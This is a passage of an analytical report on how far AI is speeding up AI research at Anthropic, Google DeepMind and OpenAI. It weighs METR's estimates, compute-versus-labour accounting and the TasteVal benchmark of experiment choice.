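Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*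 (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

### How much of the credit goes to computing power

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, makes a rough calculation:

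1. Better models come from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress in algorithms has to become about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Algorithms depend on both labor and research compute. If the two are equally important and research compute also keeps to its old path, labor has to increase by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
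3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing. After several months of faster progress from AI, Cotra suggests, it may need to be about 10.

This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is weak evidence because one figure is a rough guess and the other an informal impression. Greenblatt guesses that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 5. Kwa's 2.5 is lower still, but it is for the spring, when the company had weaker models.

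Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the second step. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their extra ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments.

If AI makes the staff 4 times as productive and the company also gives them 4 times as much research compute, the pace of research rises 4-fold in Greenblatt's formula. Labor contributes a factor of about 2.1 and compute about 1.9, so labor gets 55 percent of the credit, in line with its exponent of 0.55. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by 0.55 reduces AI's share of the acceleration to 44 percent, which is why Tadepalli puts it below half.

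The result depends on how much research compute Anthropic added. Chips are expensive, and a company that uses more of them for research has fewer left for training and customers. If research compute had only doubled in the example, labor would account for 71 percent of the acceleration, and AI's share of the total would be 57 percent.

Public figures don't show whether growth in research compute could explain an acceleration in research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about 4-fold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But this total also covers training models and serving customers. Research compute was already growing before October 2025, so it would have to have grown faster since then to explain an acceleration.

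Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute only because AI had given its staff more ideas to test, none of the acceleration would have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with all of it. But Tadepalli's lower share is the better guide to what AI would achieve at a company that couldn't buy more chips.

Extra research compute would also reduce the uplift that Cotra infers. If progress in algorithms became 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute, labor would have to be about 6 times as productive, assuming labor and compute have equal weights. If compute grew in step with labor, labor would have to be only 2.5 times as productive, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa's estimate for coding agents in the spring is also 2.5 times.

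### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal measure of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organization.

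Two companies had models that beat the earlier trend. The explanation for one was mostly AI, and for the other it was mostly ordinary investment. Benchmark scores alone can't show the cause in either case. Both explanations could be correct, since the companies may use AI differently and each measures progress with its own index.

Google DeepMind also reported that people had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This is more direct evidence about AI's role than the share of code it writes. If every change took a person equally long, handing the other 12 percent entirely to AI would make coding only about 1.14 times as fast. But AI could also save a lot of time on the 88 percent, because "steering" might mean anything from answering one question to rewriting half the program. A programmer can keep more agents busy if steering each one takes less time.

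Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, later sounded much less cautious. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than the October report, which had figures to support it. Something may also have changed in the weeks between them.

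OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). This loss measures how badly the models predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

Under standard scaling laws, we would expect a slowdown, because each 10-fold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before. If each increase cut the loss by a tenth, for example, the loss would go from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81. A faster fall is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI found better methods, used much more computing power, or both.

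But it is weak evidence about who found the methods. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which is a forecast, not a description of past advances. Nobody knows how much research each further reduction in loss takes, so a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that research is seven times as fast.

### Choosing experiments

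Most of these measurements cover work that is easy to specify or count. The case that AI could replace researchers depends more on whether AI can decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. The same coding agent runs the experiments every time, to separate the quality of the model's choices from its programming speed.

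Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 experts, using the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace held throughout, the best model in December 2025 would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempt.

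Choosing better experiments could partly make up for a shortage of chips. Getting 2.3 times as much out of each experiment is like having 2.3 times as much research compute, which would make research about 1.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Faster coding gives researchers more experiments to run on the same chips, but it doesn't make each experiment more informative.

Eight tasks are a small sample, and people had chosen the goals. METR found much weaker judgment when it left more of the choice to the models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did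 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The two results are consistent if AI is now good at finding efficient ways to reach a goal but still poor at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. One reason may be that companies can train models by rewarding success on tasks that a computer can check, as in coding and mathematics. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to remain a normal technology, told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

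But people often produce useless designs too, and METR's staff were judging whether the evaluations met METR's needs. A model might do better if it knew as much about those needs as the staff do.

### Faster people or added machines

Suppose one AI company has 1,000 researchers who work three times as fast with AI. Another has 1,000 researchers who work at their old speed, plus enough independent AI researchers to triple its output. Both companies would merge three times as much code per employee, and their models could improve at the same rate. Their results would differ only if each company doubled its number of AI agents without adding staff. The second company would get more results, provided it had the chips to test its ideas, while the first would gain little because its staff were already using as many agents as they could handle.

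Most of the evidence would fit either of these two companies. The amount of code, employees' reports, Anthropic's benchmark scores and OpenAI's pretraining loss could look the same in both. METR's trials measure what people do with AI in a given number of hours. Cotra describes the uplift as if researchers had ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people. Both claims are about the size of the effect rather than its cause.

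The few informative findings mostly suggest that AI is speeding people up rather than replacing them. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life." People at Google DeepMind were still involved in most code changes. For work that still needs people, adding agents without adding human hours should stop helping fairly soon.

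*TasteVal* is the best evidence that machines can do researchers' work as well as help with it. One model chose the experiments and another ran them, which would otherwise need a researcher and a programmer. A company with many well-defined problems could run many such pairs at once, much as OpenAI did with open problems in mathematics. Someone would still have to supply the problems, and nobody has shown that adding more pairs keeps increasing a company's overall progress.

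Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that companies publish the share of their AI research that AI performs. That would be more direct and informative than counting code, but it would leave out how much human attention each project needs, which limits how many agents the staff can keep busy.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This is only an extrapolation, but it implies that people were still leading the research in late 2026.
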